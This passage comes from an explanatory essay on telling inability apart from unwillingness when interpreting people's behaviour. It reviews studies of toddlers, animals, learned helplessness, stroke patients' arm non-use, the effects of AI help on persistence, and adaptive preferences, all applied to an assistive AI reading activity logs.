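In the next experiment, a parent asked each puppet for help with the toy, and each looked at the toy, said "No!" and hid under the table. Twelve of 16 two-year-olds still chose the competent puppet, but three-year-olds split evenly. The three-year-olds probably hadn't forgotten which puppet was better with the toy, because 6 of 8 children of about that age chose the competent puppet in a control version where the puppets only said they had no such toy at home.

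A child's choice of playmate can reflect both skill and kindness, so in a later journal paper, also called *Not So Innocent*, the researchers also asked which puppet was nicer. When neither puppet had refused anything, toddlers thought the competent one was nicer. After both had refused, the toddlers still wanted to play with the competent puppet but judged the other one nicer.

Both puppets had shown that they could work the toy, and neither tried to help. Their refusals differed only in how much effort helping would have taken. A child who looked only at outcomes would have judged the puppets equally nice. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, note that young children often give outcomes more weight than intentions when they answer questions in words.

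The toddler studies are small, and some well-known results in the field have not held up. A 2007 study reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories with 567 infants, some of whom saw the characters push an object instead. Among the infants who saw one character help and another hinder, 49.34% preferred the helper, no better than chance. Those infants were under a year old and did a different task, so the result does not contradict the toddler studies, but it is a reason to want larger samples before relying on those studies.

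### Seeing someone try

We often don't have to calculate how hard an action is for someone because we can see them try and fail. Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tested whether chimpanzees notice the difference between unwillingness and inability. A person passed fruit to 12 zoo chimpanzees through a hole in a clear panel, but on some trials did not hand it over. Sometimes the person was unwilling, and offered the fruit and pulled it back to tease the animal. At other times the person seemed willing but dropped the fruit or could not get it through the hole.

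*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* later explained that the researchers paired each unwilling act with two unable ones in which the food moved in a similar way and the person looked in the same direction. This made it harder for a chimpanzee to tell the acts apart by a simple difference in movement.

The chimpanzees begged and protested more when the person teased them than when something blocked the fruit. They also left sooner when teased than when the person was clumsy. However, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) note in *Unwilling or unable?* that begging did not differ significantly between teasing and clumsiness, and that the time before leaving did not differ significantly between teasing and a blocked hole. Each measure therefore distinguished unwillingness from only one kind of inability.

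Behne and colleagues (2005) ran a similar experiment with human infants and toys. From the age of nine months, infants reached for the toy and looked away more often when an adult teased them or kept the toy than when the adult kept dropping it. MacLean and Hare (2013), in *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos*, cite an experiment in which a partner stopped playing a game with an older child. Children were more likely to try to draw the partner back in if the partner was unable to continue than if unwilling.

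Infants can also take a visible obstacle into account when interpreting what someone does. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult turn on a light with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, compared with 21% if her hands had been full. The infants seem to have understood that the adult had no easier way to do it when her hands were full, but must have had a reason to use her head when they were free.

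Researchers have repeated the teasing experiment with several other species, including capuchin monkeys, horses and parrots, and the animals reacted differently to unwilling and unable people. The reason they did so is less clear. In an earlier study, *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, 51 dogs could walk around a barrier to reach a person, and they did so sooner when the person was unable to give them food than when the person was unwilling. But the dogs may have been responding to other cues, because the clumsy person had dropped food on the floor, where dogs often find it, and the person said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy.

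Völter and colleagues removed these clues and tested 96 dogs in two experiments. In both, the dogs stayed away from the person for longer, and spent more time sitting or lying down, when the person teased them than when the person was clumsy. But in the first experiment, they stayed away longest when a panel blocked the holes, even though the person was trying to feed them. In the second, different people did the teasing and the dropping, and the dogs showed no preference between them afterward, with 47% going first to the clumsy person. The dogs may have been judging how likely they were to get the food at that moment, without forming an opinion of the person.

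Canteloup and Meunier tested 15 Tonkean macaques. The monkeys spent 35% of the time trying to grab the food when the person was unwilling to give it to them, compared with 14% when the person was unable to because a shutter blocked the hole. They may have been reacting to the open hole, since grabbing could work only if it was open. The macaques also looked away more when the person was unable, whereas human infants looked away more when the person was unwilling. Canteloup and Meunier conclude that the monkeys used the person's movements and the physical obstacle to predict whether they would get the food.

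Scientists have the same problem when they interpret animals' behavior. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, warns that researchers too readily infer that chimpanzees can't do something because they don't do it. Some chimpanzees have the cognitive basis for social or cultural behaviors that they don't show in everyday life.

### Infants and the option not taken

Ana and Ben never try the stairs, so an observer has to think about an option they didn't take. Infants may find this difficult, although they do seem to understand effort. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants animations of a character that made more effort to reach one target than another. In the first of three experiments, the character jumped a low barrier for one target but refused a medium one. For the other target, it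 jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one.

The character then stood between the two targets with nothing in the way. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the character went to the target it had jumped the lower barrier to reach, and for 21.8 seconds when it went to the other. Experiments with ramps and gaps gave similar results, which suggests that infants were responding to effort and not just to height. The character had reached each target equally often, so infants could not have inferred its preference by counting visits.

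*Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) tested another prediction of the idea that infants of this age reason about costs and rewards. In one experiment, 24 infants watched a character repeatedly choose one kind of fruit over another, such as a banana over a strawberry. The character then chose between one banana and three. If infants expected it to want more of what it liked, they should have looked longer when it took only one. Instead, they looked longer when it took three (19.3 seconds compared with 15.0), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

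In two further experiments, each with 24 infants, the character could get identical bananas by jumping over a low wall or a high one. Infants who expect others to save effort should look longer at the high jump. The first experiment gave weak and mixed evidence that they do. The second repeated it without the sound effects, which might have been holding the infants' attention, and found no significant difference.

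Schlingloff and colleagues suggest two explanations that matter for judging ability. Infants may have assumed that the banana behind the high wall was better because the character went to so much trouble to get it. An observer who can always invent a suitable reward will never find a choice surprising, and so will learn little about ability. The infants may also have ignored the banana the character didn't choose. An observer who ignores the options a person passes up can't consider whether the person was able to take them.

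### How adults get it wrong

Liu, Ullman and colleagues note that models weighing costs against rewards predict adults' judgments in simple scenes. The 2016 review describes one experiment in which adults watched a character cross different kinds of terrain and sometimes stop to collect a package. From a single route, the model can estimate both which terrain is harder to cross and which package is worth more. It can do this because the route contains several different choices, unlike Ana and Ben's logs, which repeat a single choice.

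People's judgments about each other can match a model's predictions and still be wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues believe that we understand others correctly more often than not, but most of the experiments they review use puppets or animated characters, and the experimenter decides what those characters can do. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare people's guesses about real individuals with tests of what those individuals can do.

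The review also suggests that we may misjudge others by assuming that something is as easy for them as it is for us. In the toy example, a strong observer who assumed that fetching the toy takes everyone 1 unit of effort would conclude that a weak person who left it valued it at less than 1, when the true value could be almost 10. The observer would mistake inability for indifference. A weak observer who assumed that it takes everyone 10 units would make the opposite mistake and excuse a strong person who didn't care. We may also think someone lacks goodwill when they want to help but plan badly.

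Social psychologists call a related tendency the fundamental attribution error: people explain behavior by a person's character and give too little weight to their circumstances. Jones and Harris (1967) asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. The students took the essays as evidence of the writers' own opinions even when they knew that someone else had chosen the side they argued. People who make the same mistake about Ben would see that he never comes up to room B and decide that he is unsociable.

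Adults also consider explanations other than inability and lack of interest. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people saw two trips suggesting that a character preferred a vegetarian cafe to other restaurants, and then rated explanations for a later trip. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation when the character took one route, and to those based on avoiding temptation when it took another. Such explanations are often sensible, but they give an observer another way to explain why someone misses an option. An observer who knows that Ben wants to visit room B could attribute his absence to weak will and never consider that the stairs might have stopped him.

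Costs can be social as well as physical. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) examined how people's judgments depend on the relationship between two people who might share food, such as a burrito. The two could cut it in two with a knife, bite from the same burrito or not share at all. In one study, 237 participants judged how much a person wanted the food and how much physical effort was involved. A model that included only reward and physical effort gave the usual inferences about desire, but its predictions barely changed with the relationship. Only a model that also included social considerations reproduced the pattern in people's answers. In the building, a visitor who can climb the stairs and would like to see room B might still avoid it because of someone who works there.

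### Choosing a test

The observers in these experiments did best when they knew what someone wanted or could see them trying. A log of trips along the ramp gives an AI neither kind of information. People can also learn more by changing the situation, and the last two of the 2014 studies tested whether children know how to do this.

In one experiment, 16 children learned that a puppet preferred one treat to another and that nobody knew whether it could climb the tall box. The experimenter asked them to put one treat on each box to find out, and 14 put the favorite on the tall box. The table shows why that placement is the better test. It assumes that the favorite is worth 5 and the other treat 2, and that the effort of climbing the short box counts as 1. The effort of climbing the tall box counts as 2 for a good climber and 8 for a poor one.

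| Where the favorite is | Climber | Utility of favorite | Utility of other treat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short box | Good | 4 | 0 | Favorite |
| Short box | Poor | 4 | −6 | Favorite |
| Tall box | Good | 3 | 1 | Favorite |
| Tall box | Poor | −3 | 1 | Other treat |

The child can tell which climber is better only when the favorite is on the tall box, because both climbers will take it from the short box but only the good climber goes up the tall one.

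Jara-Ettinger and colleagues recognized that children might put the best treat on the tall box just because parents often keep treats out of reach. In the final study, the experimenter therefore placed the treats, and the children chose which puppet to test. Cookie Monster preferred cookies, Grover preferred crackers, and only one could climb the tall box. Twelve of 16 children chose the puppet whose favorite was on the tall box. Both puppets had a favorite this time, so children couldn't succeed just by picking the one with the stronger preference.

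The test works only if the puppet wants its favorite enough. If the favorite were worth 2.5 instead of 5, its utility on the tall box would be 0.5 for a good climber, less than the other treat's 1. The good climber would stay down, and the child would wrongly conclude that it couldn't climb. An AI that put something in room B to see whether Ana would come up could make the same mistake if it chose something she didn't much want.

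## Laboratory and clinical studies of people and animals that stop trying

People and animals sometimes don't go after a treat they want and can reach, though the children's test with the tall box assumes that anyone would. Suppose a visitor tried the stairs several times after an accident, failed each time and gave up. Her leg has since healed and she would still like to see room B, but she always takes the ramp, so her log matches Ana's and Ben's.

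The measures of empowerment give different values for her. Channel capacity gives her 1 bit, because the stairs would take her to room B if she used them. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on what she would do if she wanted to be in room B. She does want that and still takes the ramp, so with only the two room goals she has 0 bits, like Ben. Persuading her to try the stairs again would help her as much as a lift would, but persuasion would not help Ben.

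### Dogs that stopped jumping

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. They strapped the dogs in two groups into a harness and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For the second group, pressing the panel did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. The two groups therefore received the same amount of shock on average, but only the first could control it. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

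A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier.

| Earlier experience | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
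| Matched shocks the dog could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

The dogs that had been able to end the shocks were later about as good at jumping to escape as dogs that hadn't been shocked before, so injury or exhaustion from the shocks can't explain why the others stayed put. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs that stayed put had learned that nothing they did made a difference. Researchers call this learned helplessness, which means failing to try to escape or improve a situation after experiencing a lack of control.

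An observer who saw only the second day would probably have decided that six of the dogs couldn't jump. A successful jump didn't reliably predict another, because helpless dogs occasionally cleared the barrier and then went back to sitting through the shocks. A delay helped only if it came before a dog's first trial in the box. In an earlier experiment, dogs that waited 48 hours before that trial escaped normally. But when Seligman and Maier took the six dogs that had failed after 24 hours and retested them a week later, five failed every trial.

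Stronger shocks did not reveal the dogs' ability either. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reports that helpless dogs stayed where they were even when the shock was almost strong enough to lock their muscles. A fire alarm, which would send Ana up the stairs at once, might therefore fail to move someone who had given up. The paper quotes the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler on patients who had to be led out of a hospital fire because they would not have moved on their own.

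Seligman and colleagues then tried to cure four dogs that had failed on two separate days. They removed the barrier, leaving a low divider, and called to the dogs from the safe side. One dog began to escape reliably after 20 trials. The other three sat still, so the experimenters dragged them across on leashes. These dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 forced crossings before they began to cross by themselves. Afterward, all four escaped or avoided the shock on every trial, even with the barrier back at full height. The experiment was tiny and had no untreated group, but the change was large. It also shows that removing an obstacle may not be enough to get an animal to try again. If an AI installed a lift and the visitor with the healed leg ignored it, the AI might wrongly conclude that she had no interest in room B.

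Giving up also weakens the evidence from long logs. If everyone who can climb takes the stairs now and then, enough trips without them will show that a person can't. Suppose instead that 45% of visitors can't climb, 45% can and sometimes do, and 10% can but have given up. If a visitor who sometimes climbs has a 38% chance of making 20 trips without the stairs, as in the earlier example, the probability of inability after 20 such trips is

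0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45 × 0.38 + 0.10) = 0.62

After 1,000 trips it is 0.82, and more trips won't raise it further, because people who have given up produce the same log as people who can't climb.

### People who could have stopped the noise

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) ran a similar experiment with 96 students and a loud tone. He told one group they could stop the tone and gave them a button that worked. A second group got the same instructions and a button that did nothing. The rest skipped this stage. All the students then tried to stop the tone in a new task by sliding a knob to one side on one trial and to the other side on the next.

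Students whose button had not worked failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage. However, Hiroto did not match the amount of noise, so students with a useless button heard each tone for five seconds and those with a working one for 1.4 seconds on average. The two groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant, which is some evidence that the extra noise did not cause the failures.

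Hiroto also told half the students that the knob task depended on skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. Students who believed they were guessing switched off the warning light before the tone began on an average of 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for those who believed the task depended on skill. Both groups did the same task, so the difference in performance that a log would have recorded came entirely from what they believed about it. Their beliefs did not significantly change how often they failed to stop the tone once it had started.

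The effect can also spread from one kind of task to another. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that both insoluble problems and inescapable noise made people worse at escaping noise and at solving anagrams. Someone who does badly at a word puzzle may therefore be showing the effects of an earlier failure at something unrelated.

### Two explanations of passivity

According to the original theory, an animal compares how often a shock ends when it acts with how often it ends when it doesn't. It has no control if, for every action,

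*P*(shock ends | action) = *P*(shock ends | no action)

The animal learns that the two probabilities are equal and expects the same in the next situation, so it stops trying.

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) set out the evidence in *From helplessness to controllability*. Most of it comes from male rats that could or could not stop shocks by turning a wheel. They now think that prolonged shock itself produces passivity by strongly activating serotonin cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control. When an animal detects control, part of its prefrontal cortex quiets those cells and prevents the passivity.

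Two experiments support the newer account. In one, researchers switched off this part of the cortex in rats that could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. These rats learned to turn the wheel as well as other rats did, but later behaved as if they had never had control. In the other, researchers activated the same area in rats that couldn't stop the shocks, and these rats later escaped well. So an animal can repeatedly stop the shocks without gaining any protection from doing so. Even without any interference with the brain, female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but apparently as a habit, and having control did not protect them.

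The two theories suggest different questions for an AI trying to interpret someone's passivity. If people learn to be helpless, someone who doesn't try has probably tried something and failed. Their passivity then reflects a real inability, though perhaps an old one or one from another setting, and the AI could look for the failed attempts. If passivity is the default response to prolonged hardship, a person who avoids the stairs may never have tried them. Their avoidance would reveal little about whether they can climb, and the AI would do better to ask whether they have recently had much control over anything.

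The newer theory also makes success more important. Baratta and colleagues report that rats given control over shocks in adolescence resisted the effects of uncontrollable shocks 56 days later, whereas passivity after a single session of uncontrollable shock usually fades in two or three days. Nobody has shown that the same circuits explain why a person avoids a staircase for years, so the theory is better used to form hypotheses about Ben than to diagnose him.

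### An arm that works but stays idle

Strokes often weaken one arm. In the psychologist Edward Taub's account of learned non-use, a patient's early attempts to use the weak arm fail, so the patient switches to the other arm. The weak arm may later recover, but by then the patient has stopped trying it. Unlike the dogs, patients can usually get what they want by using the stronger arm, so nothing prompts them to find out whether the weak one has improved.

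In *Stroke recovery: he can but does he?*, Andrews and Stewart (1979) compared what 29 patients could do at a day hospital with what they did at home. For each everyday activity, between 25% and 45% of patients did worse at home. In 52% of cases, the main carer reported at least two activities that the patient could do at the hospital but didn't do at home. The gap was related more to the attitudes of patients and carers than to features of the stroke.

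WHO's classification distinguishes capacity from performance, and motion sensors can measure the gap between them. In *Clinical value of assessing motor performance in postacute stroke patients*, four patients had the maximum score on a test of arm function. One moved the affected arm for 1,346 seconds per hour of sitting, and another for only 326. The less active patient nevertheless reported using the arm almost as much as before the stroke, while the more active one reported using it rarely.

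A gap between capacity and performance doesn't prove learned non-use, because a patient who spends the afternoon reading has little reason to move either arm. To separate non-use from a lack of reason to move, researchers need to give the patient a task and see which arm they choose.

### Free choice and forced use

The Bilateral Arm Reaching Test, which Han and colleagues used in 2013 to measure non-use, does this in two stages. A light comes on at one of 100 points in front of the patient, who must reach it quickly with either hand. Later, the patient must use the weak arm. Non-use is the difference between the two results:

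non-use = targets reached with the weak arm when required − targets reached with it by choice

A patient who can reach 80% of the targets with the weak arm but chooses it for only 20% has a gap of 60 percentage points between ability and use. A patient who can reach only 20% and chooses the weak arm for 20% has no non-use, although both patients use the weak arm equally often when free to choose. The second stage reveals their difference in ability. The size of the gap still needs interpreting, because a healthy person who can reach every target with either arm, and uses each arm for half of them, has a gap of 50 points.

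The free-choice stage has to capture which arm people use when they aren't thinking about the choice. *Measuring Habitual Arm Use Post-stroke With a Bilateral Time-Constrained Reaching Task* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) tested 22 patients with different time limits, because a person in a hurry has less opportunity to choose the arm they think they should use. *Autonomy support encourages use of more-affected arm post-stroke* used the Actual Amount of Use Test, in which patients do things such as turning the pages of a photo album without knowing that anyone is assessing their arms. An AI in someone's home could easily collect this kind of evidence, but doing so in secret would take away some of the person's control over their own life.

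Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues (2025) used rewards to study arm choice in *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke*. Thirty patients, all at least six months past a stroke, saw one target in front of each arm. On some trials, the weak arm's target was worth 20 points and the other 10. With unlimited time, patients chose the stronger arm on about 2% of these trials. When they had to hurry, they chose it on about 22%, although it earned fewer points. Mistakes did not rise similarly under time pressure when the stronger arm's target was worth more, so the patients weren't just choosing at random.

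Habit is a more likely reason than speed for patients' choice of the stronger arm, because Sporn and colleagues found no significant difference in response times between the arms. However, the experiment shows ability only for a very easy movement, since the targets were 2 centimeters away and a robot supported the arms' weight. Patients also used the weak arm on most of the hurried trials in which it earned more points. Habit may matter more outside the laboratory, where tasks are harder and no points are offered. The Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute reports that, in its experiments, stroke survivors used the weak arm less as a task demanded more attention, even though they could reach with it.

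A reward can reveal an unused ability if the person has time to think. Ordinary logs contain many hurried choices, so an AI that relies on them will tend to underestimate people's abilities.

### Making people use the weak arm

Constraint-induced movement therapy targets non-use directly. The patient wears a mitt on the stronger hand and practices intensively with the weaker one. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of constraint-induced movement therapy on upper extremity function*, compared two weeks of this therapy with usual care in people whose first stroke was three to nine months earlier. The trial, called EXCITE, included 222 patients at seven institutions, according to Internal Medicine World Report's *EXCITE* (2007).

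Patients who received the therapy improved 34% more on timed arm tasks than those who received usual care, according to NEJM Clinician. On a six-point scale of how much they used the arm in daily life, the difference was 0.48 points. Patients with more severe weakness gained less function.

The assessors did not know who had received the therapy, but the patients did, and they rated their daily use themselves. The trial scores 6 out of 10 in the physiotherapy database PEDro, partly because the researchers did not conceal group allocation or follow up enough patients. The trial also admitted only patients who could extend the wrist, the thumb and two other fingers by at least 10 degrees, which limits who the results apply to. Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022), in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke*, estimate that the therapy suits only about 15% of stroke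 cases.

The improvement may not all be ability that patients had from the start, because the therapy combines a mitt with a lot of practice, and practice can create ability as well as reveal it. According to *Principles of Neurorehabilitation After Stroke Based on Motor Learning and Brain Plasticity*, a meta-analysis found no overall effect from forcing people to use the weak arm without other treatment. EXCITE therefore shows that some patients with an underused arm can come to do more with it, but not how much of the earlier shortfall was due to non-use.

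### Apathy and weakness

Some patients do little because they have lost motivation for almost everything. *Quantifying Poststroke Apathy With Actimeters* (2016) measured wrist movement in 57 patients in a rehabilitation unit. Each additional point on an apathy scale was associated with 5.6 fewer minutes of movement per hour, after adjusting for age and weakness in the affected arm. But apathy, age and weakness together explained only about a third of the variation in movement, so a motion sensor can't diagnose apathy in an individual.

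Effort-based choice tasks try to separate apathy from incapacity by adjusting the work to each person's strength. In a common version, a researcher measures a person's strongest grip, then offers rewards for squeezing to some fraction of it. At half strength, a person whose maximum is 40 kilograms squeezes to 20, and a person whose maximum is 10 squeezes to 5. Both can do this, so if one keeps refusing, weakness is an unlikely explanation. By varying the reward and the effort, the researcher can estimate how much reward each person needs before they will try.

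The flaw is that the first measurement assumes people try their hardest. Suppose an apathetic person who could manage 40 kilograms squeezes only 20. The researcher will set the half-strength target at 10, a quarter of what the person could do. The person may accept this easy offer and appear weak but willing. Clinical tests of capacity have the same problem, because someone who has given up may also give up during the test.

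### How help can produce a need for help

Ballester and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which patients who rarely use the weak arm lose function, which makes them use it even less. In a computer model by Han and colleagues, simulated patients who used the arm more than a threshold amount kept improving through everyday practice, while those who used it less got worse. Data from EXCITE fit this pattern. On average, patients whose arm function after therapy was above 3.5 on a five-point scale used the arm more a year later, and those below that level used it less. Use declined markedly over two years in about a quarter of the treated patients.

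An assistive AI can start a similar cycle. Suppose someone fetches everything from upstairs herself until she gets a robot. Each month, the robot takes over a tenth of the trips she still makes, because she accepted its help the month before. She makes 28% of the trips after a year and 8% after two. A robot that estimated her ability from these records would infer that her legs were failing and offer still more help. The estimate would be wrong at first, but if she lost strength from lack of exercise, it would gradually become right, and the later data would make the early estimate look correct.

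Experiments show that a few minutes of help from a chatbot can affect how people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three randomized trials. Some had an AI assistant that would give correct answers while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

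| Trial | People analyzed | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first trial may have kept more weak students in the group with the assistant, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared, and the difference in skipping was then smaller and not statistically significant. The difference in reading was significant.

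Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, because wrong answers weren't penalized. This goes too far, since people have more reason to skip a problem they don't know how to solve. Something besides skipping also seems to have changed. In the second trial, people who had used the assistant solved 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. They may have learned less from the earlier problems or made less effort on the later ones, but the scores don't show which.

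In the second trial, the 61% who said they mainly asked the assistant for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications skipped 5%. People chose how to use it, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who asks for hints. The trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterward. They are good evidence that answers on demand can reduce unaided performance for a short time, and weaker evidence that people stop trying. It is still unknown whether months of such help would produce something like learned non-use.

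An AI could guard against the cycle by sometimes withholding help and recording what the person does, but a single unaided trial could mislead it as the original log did. The visitor with the healed leg would probably take the ramp again if a robot stopped fetching things for her. The AI would learn more by arranging for someone to climb with her, several times if necessary, so that she had a chance to find out she could do it.

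## Preferences that shrink to fit the available options

The visitor with the healed leg has given up on the stairs but would still like to see room B. Another person in her position might stop wanting to see it. Suppose Ben used to visit room B every week, until an illness weakened his legs. He missed the room at first, but later decided that it was drafty and the company dull, and he would now say he prefers room A. He can't climb the stairs, and that is why he no longer wants to visit room B.

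An AI that assumes Ben is either unable or unwilling will go wrong here, because he is both. If it asked him what he wanted and believed his honest answer, it could conclude that his preferences explained his log and that his legs were fine.

Philosophers call a preference like Ben's adaptive, meaning it has shrunk to fit the options a person believes they have. A false belief can have this effect too. If Ana misread a sign and thought the stairs were closed, she could lose interest in room B.

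### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster introduced the term in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), a collection about the view that the best policy gives people the most welfare. He developed it in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), named after the fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster argues that the fox's opinion can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks them sour only because he can't have them. Someone who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss, because the fox doesn't want the grapes.

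In Elster's account, the fox changes his mind without choosing to. Wanting things we can't have is unpleasant, and something like a drive relieves the tension by weakening the desire. Elster says the process takes place "behind my back".

A Stoic or a Buddhist may reach a similar state on purpose, by noticing the frustration, understanding it and deciding to want less. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it compatible with autonomy. People who plan their wants usually learn to value what they have, while the fox belittles what he can't have, often more than he needs to. In Elster's example, a man in a disappointing marriage can learn to value his wife's good points or dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him.

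Learning can also change a preference. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to like it may have discovered what city life is like, or may just have got used to it. Elster's test is whether the worker's old preference for the farm returns after moving back. If it does, the worker had adapted, since knowledge would normally survive the move back. He admits that this test is imperfect, because an addiction can survive the move too.

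Wishful thinking changes people's beliefs but not their wants. An employee who misses a promotion may decide that his bosses fear his ability, which is a mistaken belief, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what he wants. An AI could correct the mistaken belief with information. If Ben avoids room B because he wrongly thinks it is now a storeroom, a photograph of the room might be enough to interest him again.

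Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that sour grapes undermine autonomy but argues that Elster never satisfactorily distinguishes them from character planning. Having a cause doesn't set sour grapes apart, because both processes have causes. Nor is it enough that adaptation is unconscious, because the processes that make us want food and sleep are unconscious too and hardly threaten our autonomy. Colburn proposes instead that an adaptive preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he told himself that he does so because he can't reach them, whereas a Stoic can say exactly why she stopped wanting them.

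This suggests a test that doesn't need a lift. Someone could tell Ben that he may have stopped liking room B because of the stairs, and see whether he changes his mind. However, he might reject a true explanation out of pride or accept a false one out of politeness.

Elster offers two indirect checks. If a person wants to do something and knows they are free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. Ana knows she could go upstairs, so her preference for room A isn't sour grapes. But an AI with only her log can't use this check, because it is trying to find out whether she could go upstairs. The second check is more practical. Someone who wants many things they can't have probably doesn't adjust their wants to what they can have. If Ben often complains about the bus he can't board and the theater he can't get into, his lack of interest in room B is more believable.

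### Widows and widowers in Bengal

Amartya Sen applies a similar idea to poverty and the position of women. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987), he argues that people with little hope of change may take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this protects them from disappointment. Someone who measured their welfare by how satisfied they are would find little wrong. Sen also warns that a lack of protest is poor evidence that people have equal shares.

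The best-known example comes from 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, when the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta. Among the widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", even though widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes these figures from Sen's earlier work, and the Pomona College course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) quote her account. This is probably the survey that Lal and Seal published in 1949 as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*.

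The gap is very large, but adaptation is only one possible reason for it. The widows may have had a lower standard for good health, which would fit Sen's account, or they may have thought it improper to complain to an official. Other notes from Pomona College record a suggestion that the women had different priorities. Sen mentions that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer for her whole family. The comparison relies on what was true of widows in general, so showing that these widows misjudged their health would require checking their answers against medical examinations of the same women. The women also rated their health rather than saying what they wanted, so the survey is better evidence that deprived people underreport their problems than that they have lost the desire to be well.

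Sen therefore prefers to judge how people are doing by their functionings, which are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to them. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Sen counted about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 97 in poorer countries taken together. If India had had Africa's ratio of women to men, about 30 million more women would have been living there, a shortfall that a survey of contentment could have missed completely.

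Empowerment has a similar advantage over satisfaction as a measure. Elster recalls the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that if freedom meant getting what we want, a ruler could make people freer by conditioning them to want less. An AI that aimed only to satisfy Ben's wishes could likewise succeed by making him lose interest in room B, but his channel capacity would stay at 0 bits.

Modest wants can also reduce people's options. Sen describes a household as a group whose members gain by cooperating but compete over how to divide the gains. Other things being equal, a woman who sees less value in her own well-being gets a worse deal. If that deal includes less schooling or no paid work, she will bargain from a weaker position next time. Ben would be at a similar disadvantage if an AI sent lifts to whoever asked most insistently. He wouldn't ask, so he wouldn't get one, and he would then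 have even less reason to think about room B.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She defends a list of central human capabilities, many of which people have historically preferred not to grant women. Her chapter on adaptive preferences in *Women and Human Development* opens with a quotation from Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made films. Datania found that other self-employed women who saw her at work gained the confidence to try things that had seemed impossible. Seeing someone else succeed can change what people believe is open to them without anyone overruling their preferences.

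### Would the preference survive if the option opened?

An obvious test for adaptation is to ask what the person would want if they had the option. Ben's preference for room A is adaptive if he prefers A when he can reach only A, but would prefer room B if he could reach both and nothing else had changed.

Elster tentatively proposes a related condition for autonomous preferences. Suppose a person has one set of preferences with feasible set *S*₁ and another with feasible set *S*₂. Write *x P*₁ *y* if they strictly prefer *x* to *y* in the first case, and *P*₂ for the second. Then there should be no pair of options for which

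*x P*₁ *y* and *y P*₂ *x*

A change in the available options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a preference. Suppose Ben preferred room B before his illness. He meets this condition if he now doesn't mind which room he is in, but not if he now prefers room A. In Elster's own example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once he is inside and can no longer be free, he comes to rank being a guard above even being free.

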